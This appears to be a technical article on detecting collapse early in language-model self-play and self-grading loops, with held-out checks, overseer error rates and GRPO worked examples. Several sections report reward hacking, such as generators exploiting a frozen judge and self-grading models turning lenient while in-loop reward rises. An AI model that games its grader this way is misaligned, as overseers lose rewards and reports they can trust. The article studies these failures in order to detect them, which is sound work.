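# Early Detection of Collapse in Self-Play and Overseer Training

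## How self-play and overseer training collapse

In self-play, a model learns from tasks, opponents or grades that it or a copy of it produces. AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way. Self-play is attractive for training language models because it needs few human-written problems or human labels. Overseer training is closely related, but it trains an overseer, which is a judge, critic or verifier whose verdicts serve as reward or oversight. The overseer often has the same weights as the model it grades.

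Self-play and overseer training both run as loops, and both can collapse. Collapse is a lasting state in which the loop has met its own objective, or stalled on it, while the ability its designers wanted stops improving or disappears. In-loop scores (rewards, pass rates and win rates computed from the loop's own tasks, graders and opponents) may keep rising throughout. Measuring the loss directly requires a held-out reference, which is an evaluation whose tasks, answers and opponents never influence training. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed systems of this kind and found that many plateau or collapse after a few rounds.

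### Proposer and solver

In the most common loop a proposer writes training tasks and a solver answers them. Some papers call the proposer the challenger or conjecturer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, put a single language model in both roles and gave it no human-written tasks. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, ran a similar loop on small Python programs, and one step of it goes like this:

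1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program, and the output becomes the correct answer.
3. A filter decides whether the task enters the training pool. In its strict setting, the program must run without error and give the same output twice.
4. The solver samples 16 answers to a task from the pool, each a prediction of the output.
5. The solver earns reward for correct answers. The proposer earns more the lower the solve rate, which is the share of sampled answers that the grader marks correct.
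6. The trainer updates the model on both sets of rewards.

Step 5 already contains a problem, because a proposer rewarded only for low solve rates does best by proposing impossible tasks. Zhao and colleagues therefore set the proposer's reward to zero when the solver always or never succeeds, and to one minus the solve rate otherwise. For example, a task solved one time in eight earns a reward of 0.875.

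Step 2 is not always available. R-Zero, a self-play system for mathematics, has no interpreter. As Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Questioning the Questions*, R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the proposer most when half the samples agree with that answer.

The filter in step 3 mattered more than the rewards. With the strict filter, accuracy rose from about 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 under every reward scheme Pu and colleagues tried. Without it, accuracy ended below 0.01 under all four schemes. Solvers rewarded for agreement among their own answers settled on wrong answers that agreed with one another. When the reward was for matching the interpreter, the pool filled with programs whose output changes from run to run, so even a truthful reward carried no information. In a miniature language whose programs give the same output every time they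 run, only the solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed.

### Generator and overseer

In self-play and overseer training, a generator writes several answers to a prompt, an overseer model scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used one model as both generator and overseer. The model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), the overseer marks yes or no for each item on a checklist for the prompt, and the reward is the fraction marked yes.

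Debate adds a second player. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tests a version in which a generator solves a competition-style mathematics problem and a critic then critiques the solution. A weaker judge model reads the question, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A longer version lets the generator reply before the vote.

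The critic is meant to point out flaws that the judge would miss on its own. This seems to work, within limits. When the generator trained with only the judge, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher and stayed near the peak for many more steps.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate the answers a human reaches with the model's help. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too hard for a person to perform or judge directly. A human splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and the human combines the results into an answer. The model then learns, by supervised learning, to give that answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the human and the model together can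 answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. To save the human's time, a second model learns to imitate the human's decisions and generates most of the training data.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a human answering questions with access to a model M. The procedure is to train M repeatedly to imitate Amp(M).

The loop's only standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human combines the subanswers, so a wrong subanswer that goes unnoticed becomes part of what the model learns next. On five toy algorithmic tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that learning was stable and almost as fast as training on the true answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the questions in those experiments, so they provide little evidence about how the loop behaves when questions are split badly.

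Newer systems combine self-play with overseer training. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) trains a proposer, a solver and a judge in turn. The judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them. The solver's answer ranks above the proposer's, and an answer assembled from subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt. The system improved through at least ten iterations, while the self-play systems used for comparison degraded after two. The method assumes that the higher-ranked answer is typically better. If assembled answers stopped being better, the judge would learn the wrong preference.

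### When the roles share weights

When roles share weights, one network plays every role and only the prompt differs. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds the proposer's loss to the solver's and takes a single gradient step on the sum. In the debate experiments, roughly half of each batch trains the generator and half trains the critic, and both halves update the same model. R-Zero instead starts with two copies of the same model and trains them alternately.

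Since every role runs on the same parameters, a training step that raises reward in one role can alter behaviour in another, even if that change was not rewarded. The danger is clearest when the model grades itself. A generator graded by a separate, frozen overseer can raise its reward only by changing its answers, but if the two share weights, the reward can also rise because the overseer has become more lenient. Dash and colleagues let a model train on its own verdicts without safeguards, and both its answers and its grading became worse. By step 400, its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that simple rules can check, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the measured reward had improved.

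Separate weights remove only that one route. The judge in the debate experiments was frozen, and the generator without a critic exploited it anyway.

Shared updates may also speed up the loss of variety. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tracked policy entropy, the average uncertainty of a model's next-token distribution, in a small Absolute Zero model. Entropy fell faster when they trained both the proposer and the solver than when they trained only the solver. They suspect that two sets of gradients double the pressure on the model, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

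### The update rule

Many of these loops use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The trainer samples a group of answers to one question, called a rollout group, and scores each answer. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Every token in the answer receives this same advantage. Training makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group mean. One further term limits the size of each update, and another keeps the model close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

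In a group of 16 answers with rewards of 0 or 1, if eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it has an advantage of about +3.9, and the others about −0.26. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. The advantages are then zero, so the model learns nothing from such a zero-variance group.

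The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of enlarging updates for groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as the example shows. This is useful when a group contains a rare correct answer. But if an overseer accepts one of 16 wrong answers, that answer also gets an advantage of +3.9.

Advantages depend only on the differences between rewards within a group. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, so a rising average reward does not by itself show that the model is learning.

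### Where the loops end up

Collapsed runs differ in their details but tend to reach one of a few end states:

- Tasks become too easy or impossible. The proposer in *Absolute Zero* tended to write programs that return their input unchanged, as Liu and colleagues recount.
- Answers agree but are wrong. In unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, Pu and colleagues saw the gap between agreement and accuracy reach almost 1.0, its maximum, within about 200 steps.
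- The overseer accepts or rejects everything. Zhou's self-judging model passed 94% of its answers when about 20% were correct, and in early debate runs without word limits Kenton and colleagues saw the critic win on almost every prompt.
- Strategies cycle. A rock-paper-scissors player that trains only against its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and beats its predecessor every time.
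- Outputs repeat. The solver of Kuba and colleagues took to answering most queries in Python, whether or not that helped, because the reward model scored it highly.

Under GRPO, impossible tasks, unanimous wrong answers and an overseer that always gives the same verdict all produce zero-variance groups, which leave little of the update except the pull towards the reference model. This helps to explain why collapse lasts, and some collapses cannot be reversed at all. But the reward is near zero when the tasks are impossible and near its maximum when all answers agree or the overseer accepts everything, which is easy to mistake for success. Cycling may not stall the updates, so a search for vanishing learning signals can miss it.

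### What counts as early warning

A signal gives early warning only if it changes while developers can still return to a sound checkpoint or repair the filter or the overseer. The lead time is the number of training steps between an alarm and the collapse that follows. A false alarm is an alarm on a run that does not later collapse. Early warning matters most where correct answers are scarce because, as Kenton and colleagues note, developers without them cannot tell which checkpoint was best.

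Lead time depends on which event a warning is meant to precede, and papers use "collapse" and similar words for different events. Decoupling is when a metric stops tracking what it used to track, such as when agreement rises but accuracy does not. The turn is when held-out performance peaks and starts to fall. Complete failure is when the ability is gone, or worse than before training, and does not recover. Chu and colleagues are describing the turn when they write that other systems degrade after two iterations. Pu and colleagues mostly mean complete failure, with accuracy near zero, but they also found that training-side metrics can decouple while validation accuracy still holds.

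All of this happened to R-Zero in the ten rounds that Li and colleagues followed. The share of valid questions, those without missing conditions or contradictions, fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.10 in round three, then fell to 34.60 by round ten, below the base model's 46.17. Even on valid questions, the solver's most common answer was correct only about 2% of the time by round ten.

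An alarm in round four would have come one round after the turn and six rounds before round ten, so the same alarm could be reported as useless or as excellent. A signal also doesn't have to get steadily worse. The share of valid questions was back up to 49.0% by round ten, when the benchmark score was far below its peak. A single dip in performance is weak evidence of collapse, because the repaired system that Li and colleagues built also fluctuated between rounds and reached its best score in the last one.

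The available signals differ in what they can detect and what they require. Some need only the logs that training already produces, others need answers labelled as right or wrong, and one needs an additional training run.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between in-loop score and held-out reference | Rewards that rise without any gain in ability | Labelled answers |
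| Overseer's acceptance rates on right and on wrong answers | An overseer that no longer separates the two | Labelled answers |
| Disagreement between the overseer and an independent check | Errors that the generator and overseer share | A second checker, and labelled answers to test it |
| Distribution of solve rates, including the share of zero-variance groups | Tasks that are too easy or impossible | Training logs only |
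| Diversity of tasks and outputs | Repetition | Training logs, and often a model to group similar tasks |
| Policy entropy | Narrowing of the model's choices | Training logs only |
| pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct | Loss of solutions the model could once find | Labelled answers |
| Exploitability, or how much a policy loses against its worst-case opponent relative to optimal play | Cycling and brittle strategies | Extra training, of an agent that learns only to beat one frozen policy |

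## Comparing the loop's own scores with answers it never sees

The most direct check on a self-play run is to score every saved checkpoint on a held-out reference and see whether that score rises as fast as the in-loop score.

### Building the check

For a proposer-solver loop the check takes four steps:

1. Before training, collect tasks of the kind the proposer will write, with answers from a source outside the loop, such as an interpreter or a published answer key.
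2. Fix the prompt, the sampling temperature, the number of answers per task and the code that extracts final answers, so that only the model changes between checkpoints.
3. At each checkpoint, score the solver on these tasks and log the in-loop score from the same training step.
4. Plot the in-loop score minus the held-out accuracy, along with the two curves themselves.

The initial size of this gap means little, because the training and held-out tasks differ in difficulty. The change in the gap since the first few checkpoints is the useful measure. The separate curves are also needed, because the gap can widen harmlessly when in-loop score and held-out accuracy both rise but the in-loop score rises faster.

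Sometimes developers can also grade the training answers twice, once with the loop's own reward and once against true answers. For example, the reward might be agreement among the solver's answers, while an interpreter could supply the true answer to each task. The difference between the two grades is a same-task gap. Measuring it removes the problem of unequal difficulty, but developers need true answers to tasks that the proposer has just invented.

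Liu and colleagues note that some self-play systems periodically recalibrate the verifier with ground-truth data. That data can't also serve as the test. Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score is a milder leak, because it favours checkpoints that scored well partly by chance. A second, untouched set gives a fairer final estimate.

### Sampling error

Held-out accuracy is an estimate, and on a small test it moves a good deal by chance. If the true accuracy is p and the test has n independent items, the standard error is

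SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 20% accuracy, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 128 items and 1.1 points with 1,319 items, the size of the test set in GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. About 95% of readings fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so a solver that is right 20% of the time can score anywhere from 13% to 27% on the 128-item test without having changed.

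The difference between two checkpoints' scores includes the sampling error of both. If each were tested on different items, the standard error of the difference would be 5.0 points with 128 items per checkpoint and 1.6 with 1,319. Testing both on the same items usually gives a smaller error, since most items come out the same way twice. If b of n items go from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, the standard error of the change is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-language model on questions about thrown objects before and after self-play. On about 410 items, 69 went from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong, a net gain of 8.8 points. The paired standard error is 2.4 points, whereas treating the two scores as independent would give 3.5. The paired calculation requires developers to save the result for every item, not just the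 average.

Sampling more answers per problem helps less than it seems to. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) averages 32 answers per problem on AIME, a competition that sets 30 problems a year. Averaging removes most of the randomness in the answers and so makes comparisons on those problems more precise, but the test still covers only 30 problems. The paper's 4-billion-parameter solver scored 10.3 on AIME 2025 before training and 9.6 after it, while its average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose by about seven points. Someone who monitored only AIME 2025 might therefore have stopped a successful run.

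### Scores on different scales

Subtraction makes sense only when both scores are in the same units. A reward that includes, say, a bonus for correct formatting is not an accuracy. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, get round this by converting each curve to a measure of progress,

u(t) = (R(t) − R₀) / (R∞ − R₀)

where R₀ is the fitted starting value and R∞ the fitted plateau. They plot held-out progress against training progress. Points on the diagonal mean that both advance at the same pace, and points below it mean that the held-out score lags. They also estimate how quickly each curve approaches its plateau and divide the held-out rate by the training rate, so that a value near 1 is healthy and a value near 0 is not. Their runs trained three models on GSM8K with true answers and no self-play. Two of the three lagged when the rollout group had only four answers.

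Both readings have weaknesses as alarms. The plateau comes from a fit to the whole run, so during training it is a guess. The ratio becomes unreliable once the training reward saturates, because its denominator approaches zero. Evaluating every 100 steps, as Ghosh and colleagues did, left too few points for a good fit in some runs. Dividing each curve by its own plateau also removes information about its height. If a held-out score rises from 20% to 22% while the training reward rises from 20% to 90%, the two can still lie on the diagonal, and only the plain gap would show the 68-point difference.

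### Switching the filter off

Pu and colleagues relied on the same-task gap in their Python experiments, which trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps. When they rewarded the solver for agreement, each answer's reward was the fraction of the 16 answers in its rollout group that matched it, counting itself. The gap is the average of this reward minus the share of answers that match the interpreter's output.

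If all 16 answers are the same and wrong, the gap is 1. If 12 share one wrong answer and four are right, the average reward is (12² + 4²)/16² = 0.625, the accuracy is 0.25, and the gap is 0.375. If 12 are right and the other four all differ from one another, the average reward is 0.58, the accuracy is 0.75, and the gap is −0.17. Positive and negative gaps partly cancel when averaged across tasks, so it helps to look at the gap for each task as well.

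The experiment had seven configurations. The proposer's reward depended on the solver's accuracy, measured against either the interpreter's output or the proposer's claimed output.

| Reference for the proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Filter | Final accuracy, Python | Final accuracy, miniature language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Match with interpreter | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
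| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Match with interpreter | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Proposer's claim | Match with interpreter | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 in the miniature language. The miniature-language test had 150 items, which gives a standard error of about four points. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are therefore clear changes, but 0.50 and 0.58 are not.

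The gap reached about 1.0 within 200 steps in the unfiltered agreement runs but stayed near zero with the filter on, even when neither role had access to the interpreter. Solvers from the unfiltered runs got worse at the trained task, and also at predicting a program's input from its output and at writing code.

The other two unfiltered Python runs rewarded answers that matched the interpreter's output. Their same-task gap is always zero because the reward and the accuracy are the same number. Held-out accuracy still collapsed, and only a separate test could have detected the collapse. This is the main reason to run both versions of the check where possible.

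Surprisingly, of the two unfiltered runs that rewarded agreement, the one whose proposer was scored against the interpreter collapsed faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers converged more easily. Whatever the cause, accurate scoring in one part of the loop does not justify checking the rest less often.

Partial credit can make a loop's scores overstate its accuracy, even when the grader has the true answer. Hu and colleagues examined self-play with a physics simulator and a reward that rose as predictions got closer to the truth. Over 100 rounds, forward predictions earned an average reward of 0.37 with no exact answers. Two other kinds of task averaged 0.66 and 0.79 with exact accuracy below 7%. The model had learned to make safe guesses, such as a starting velocity of zero. Its overall scores on three outside benchmarks changed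 by less than two points, so the loop had stalled rather than destroyed an ability. Logging exact accuracy alongside the graded reward would have revealed the problem with almost no extra work, because the simulator already had the answers.

### Letting some bad tasks through

Real filters are rarely perfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested leaky ones. They admitted each failing program with a fixed probability, the leak rate, and ran the loop at seven rates from 0 to 1. Neither role's reward used the interpreter. The leak rate applies only to failing programs, so the share of admitted tasks that are bad also depends on how many proposals fail. At a 5% leak rate, about 5% of admitted tasks would be bad if half of all proposals failed, and about 31% would be bad if nine in ten failed.

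The results are averages from late in each run. With no leak, the training gap was 0.16, and accuracy was 0.674 on an in-domain probe, a held-out set of tasks like those used in training. With a 5% leak, the gap rose to 0.44, but probe accuracy fell only to 0.668. Probe accuracy was 0.651 with a 20% leak and 0.004 with a 40% leak.

Pu and colleagues also tracked a mixed aggregate, which includes easier tasks and tasks from other domains. At a 40% leak, the aggregate rose from 0.313 before training to 0.329. A developer comparing those two numbers would have seen a normal model that had improved slightly. The aggregate ended below its starting value only at a 70% leak, where it fell from 0.316 to 0.305.

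The average hid the failure partly because the untrained model solved just 14% of the in-domain tasks, so there was little to lose. If those tasks made up a third of the aggregate, failing all of them would lower it by less than five points, and a gain of seven points on the rest would offset that. The untrained model's score was also a poor baseline, because an aggregate of 0.329 beats it but is well below the 0.619 reached with the strict filter. It is safer to plot each part of the test separately and to compare each checkpoint with the run's best score as well as its first.

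The sweep is evidence that the training gap is more sensitive than the probe, since a small leak moves the gap but only a much larger one moves the probe. However, each point comes from a different run, so the sweep does not show that the gap moves first within a run, or by how many steps. The jump in the gap would have been a false alarm in the run with a 5% leak, because late-stage accuracy held up. Some of the jump may also come directly from admitting programs without a stable output. These programs have no reliable answer to match, so they can lower training accuracy before the solver itself changes.

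Pu and colleagues trained with the strict filter for 150 steps and then opened a 5% leak. Accuracy kept pace with the strict run until step 400, but at step 450 it was 0.420, against 0.674 in the strict run, and at step 500 it was 0.481 against 0.686. The harm took at least 250 steps to appear, so a run that looks safe may not have gone on long enough. This is a single run, and it had partly recovered by step 500. It also compares only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the loop's own scores and the hidden answers would have given advance warning.

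### Self-derived rewards help at first

Agreement rewards can work well for a while, which makes them hard to monitor. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied them without a proposer, on a fixed set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The solver, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, earned reward for matching its own most common answer. Early in training, it matched, and sometimes beat, a model trained with true answers on three competition benchmarks. Then benchmark accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Reward accuracy, which measures how well the self-derived rewards match a true grader's, also fell. The researchers tuned four settings across five kinds of self-derived reward, and nearly every setting eventually degraded. Even the most stable ones collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

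Their explanation is that these rewards sharpen whatever the model already prefers. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. The policy that maximizes the reward under that penalty gives the majority answer a probability of

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). A real training step raises them by less. If each step doubled the odds, an answer that started at 30% would reach 93% after five steps. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the model improves on problems where its most common answer is correct and loses its occasional correct answers on the others.

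This explains the early gains and why accuracy has a ceiling. If the majority answers never changed, accuracy would settle at the share of problems whose first majority answer was correct. This does not by itself explain the later fall, because the proof assumes that majority answers stay the same, and accuracy can drop towards zero only if correct majority answers become wrong.

He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps when they trained on 32 or 128 problems, but models trained on 512 or more collapsed. The model trained on 512 problems also drifted about twice as far from its starting policy as the one trained on 32. They suspect that training on a small set changes a few isolated answers, whereas training on a large one shifts the whole model.

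How long the good phase lasts depends heavily on the base model. With the same reward and training problems, reward accuracy fell to near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Evaluating every 100 steps would have missed Llama's whole decline. He and colleagues propose a short diagnostic run to find the Model Collapse Step, at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. They use it to choose base models and say it needs no true answers, but although the training doesn't need them, measuring reward accuracy does. An alarm set at 1% would come far too late. A diagnostic run could still help developers decide how often to evaluate the real run, particularly because harsher settings bring on collapse sooner while roughly preserving the ranking of models.

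### Label accuracy in R-Zero

In R-Zero the tasks also change, and agreement is a poor warning signal because the loop holds it roughly constant. The loop rewards the proposer for 50% agreement and trains the solver only on questions where three to seven of ten answers match the majority. Huang and colleagues measured pseudo-label accuracy, the share of questions whose majority answer is right. They took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. Label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% to 63%. With standard errors of about three points, the overall fall is clear, but the last drop of six points could be chance.

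A second measurement used Gemini's answers as the true answers and also tracked the average score on mathematics benchmarks. It included a version in which the proposer and solver share weights.

| Training step | Benchmark average, separate weights | Label accuracy, separate weights | Benchmark average, shared weights | Label accuracy, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
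| 30 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 45 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 60 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

With separate weights, label accuracy fell 22 points while the benchmark average was still rising slowly. An alarm on the first drop, at step 30, would have given early warning, 15 steps before the benchmark peaked. But there is no obvious place to set the threshold, because a model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when its labels were still 70.6% accurate, while the 4-billion-parameter model was at its best at 48.8%. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels are not the only cause of the decline, and suggest that training on self-written data also narrows the model or amplifies its biases.

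Measured accuracy also depends on which model supplies the reference answers. At step 45, label accuracy was 63% when measured against GPT-4o's answers and 48.8% when measured against Gemini's. The samples may differ, but a 14-point gap is too large to ignore, and neither model can correctly answer a question with missing conditions. Developers who use a model to supply reference answers should keep the same one throughout and track how accuracy changes rather than rely on its absolute level.

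*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline after about three rounds, while R-Zero's penalty for repeated questions, another in-loop measure, kept improving. But in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), label accuracy rose steadily over three iterations in a loop that started from a small set of easy labelled problems, even as it moved on to harder ones.

### False alarms

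A proposer that does its job makes the tasks harder, and the solver's accuracy on them can then drop even as the solver improves. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving each solver the questions from every round and grading its answers against GPT-4o's. The figures are percentages:

| Questions from | Base model | Solver at step 15 | Solver at step 30 | Solver at step 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
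| Step 15 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Step 30 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Step 45 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 |

The last solver scores highest on all three question sets, though 200 questions are too few to establish its lead. Solvers can still appear to get worse in a training log, which usually pairs each solver with the questions from its own round. Measured that way, accuracy falls from 59.0 to 51.5 to 50.5.

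The step-15 solver's score dropped from 59.0 on the first set to 47.0 on the last with no change to its weights, and Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the questions got harder. They probably did, but that may not explain the whole 12-point drop. The solver had trained on questions like those in the first set, which would raise its score there. The base model, which had trained on none of them, dropped by only four points.

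Developers can also use this design as a routine check. They can freeze an early solver and run it on each new batch of tasks. They can also save an early batch of tasks and run each new solver on it. If the frozen solver's accuracy drops on new tasks, the tasks have changed, though they may be broken rather than harder. If the current solver's accuracy drops on the saved tasks, the solver has changed.

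A held-out set may also differ from the training tasks in format or subject, so a fall in its score may have little to do with the ability that the loop trains. When Hu and colleagues stopped updating the proposer, accuracy on CausalPhys, a benchmark of real-world videos, was 15.0%, compared with 54.5% for the full system. But the evaluation could parse only 26% of the answers. If the rest counted as wrong, about 58% of the parsed answers were correct, roughly the same as in the full system. On ContPhy, a benchmark of simulated cloth, ropes and fluids, almost every answer could be parsed, yet accuracy was still 17.9%, compared with 39.5% for the full system. The drop on CausalPhys therefore looks mostly like a formatting problem, while the drop on ContPhy looks like a real loss of ability. Logging the share of answers that can be parsed at every checkpoint helps distinguish the two.

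The same-task gap can also raise false alarms. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps none of the majority answers was right, while agreement among the samples kept rising. By that measure the run had failed completely, but the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. In another experiment, a model checked its own answers to arithmetic puzzles. Reward accuracy, which combines the checker's errors on right and wrong answers, dipped at around step 200 and then recovered, while the solver's true score rose throughout. A bad same-task reading is therefore a reason to run the held-out test immediately, but it is not enough to stop training.

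### Blind spots

The check fails when the test is too easy or too hard for the model. The 4-billion-parameter R-Zero solver reached 92% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that a model can still answer after losing its hardest skills. OctoThinker-3B, another model that Huang and colleagues trained, scored zero on AIME 2024 both before and after training, so that test could not have shown any loss. A useful test contains tasks that the model solves some of the time. Developers need to add harder tasks as the model improves and keep the old ones for comparison.

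Leaked answers are harder to notice. If the test questions appeared in the pretraining data, or the proposer reproduces them from memory as training tasks, the model can keep its score by recalling answers even after its reasoning gets worse. Searching the proposer's tasks for near-copies of test questions catches only the second kind of leak. Using problems written after the model's training cutoff, or generated by a program with new numbers, reduces both risks.

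A held-out test also covers only the abilities for which someone has written answers. In 100 rounds, the first physics loop that Hu and colleagues examined produced no questions about what would have happened if an object had been absent, because the simulator ran each scene only once. The in-loop score therefore couldn't measure that ability, and only outside benchmarks with separate categories could. Open-ended writing and advice often have no answer key, so developers have to use an overseer's verdicts as the reference, and any error in those verdicts carries over into the gap between the two scores.

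## Measuring whether the overseer still separates right from wrong

An overseer that accepts or rejects answers is a classifier, and developers with labelled answers can measure its errors as they would those of a medical test. Two rates describe it:

- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

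An overseer that separates right from wrong has a high TPR and a low FPR. Both rates are 1 if an overseer accepts everything and 0 if it rejects everything.

### How the pass rate rises without better answers

The pass rate is the share of all answers that the overseer accepts. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so

pass rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

Suppose 60% of answers are right, the TPR is 0.95 and the FPR is 0.2. The pass rate is then 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65. If the FPR rises to 0.6, the pass rate becomes 0.57 + 0.24 = 0.81, even though the answers haven't improved. The pass rate would also be about 0.81 if the overseer stayed the same and the generator's accuracy rose from 60% to 81%.

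Two summary measures can tell these cases apart. Youden's J is TPR − FPR. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the overseer's verdicts and the true labels. If TP and FP count the right and wrong answers that the overseer accepts, and FN and TN the right and wrong answers that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Both measures equal 1 for a perfect overseer and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. When the overseer gives every answer the same verdict, MCC becomes zero divided by zero, and most software returns 0.

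| Case | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Pass rate | J | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| More lenient overseer | 60% | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Better generator | 81% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Much better generator | 95% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Overseer that rejects nearly everything | 60% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

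The fourth row shows a false alarm. The overseer has not changed, but its MCC has fallen from 0.77 to 0.58 because few wrong answers remain. MCC equals J multiplied by √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (pass rate × (1 − pass rate))), so it can change when only the generator's accuracy changes. The effect is small when accuracy is between 60% and 81%, but near 95% it is large enough to mislead, and J is the safer measure.

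J also affects training directly. A right answer earns an average reward equal to the TPR, and a wrong one earns the FPR. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves only the difference between the two rates, J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, explains that the learning signal is therefore proportional to J, provided that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor. More training will leave the model's performance unchanged if J is zero and make it worse if J is negative, so *Rate or Fate?* (2026) advises measuring J early.

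However, a positive J does not guarantee success. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2. One model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Another, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% were flipped, which gives a J of 0.4.

### What the gap can and cannot reveal

The identity also explains what the same-task gap measures when the reward is an overseer's verdict. Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives

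gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × (1 − TPR)

The overseer's pass rate minus the share of answers that are correct equals the share of all answers it wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. These two kinds of error can cancel. If 60% of answers are correct and the overseer has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, the pass rate is also 60% and the gap is zero, though the overseer misjudges 24% of the answers.

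A large positive gap is more informative because it means the FPR is high. The TPR cannot exceed 1, so the FPR must be at least (pass rate − accuracy) / (1 − accuracy). Zhou's self-judging model, which passed 94% of its answers when about 20% were correct, must have accepted more than 90% of its wrong answers. Developers can calculate this minimum from the pass rate and an estimate of accuracy on the same tasks, without matching verdicts to individual answers.

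### Which answers to label

The labelled answers should come from the current generator, because an overseer can still score perfectly on an old test set after the generator has learned to write new kinds of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one, so its FPR rose from 0.32 to 0.83 with no change to the verifier. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter, so a change in the mix of problems can change the TPR too.

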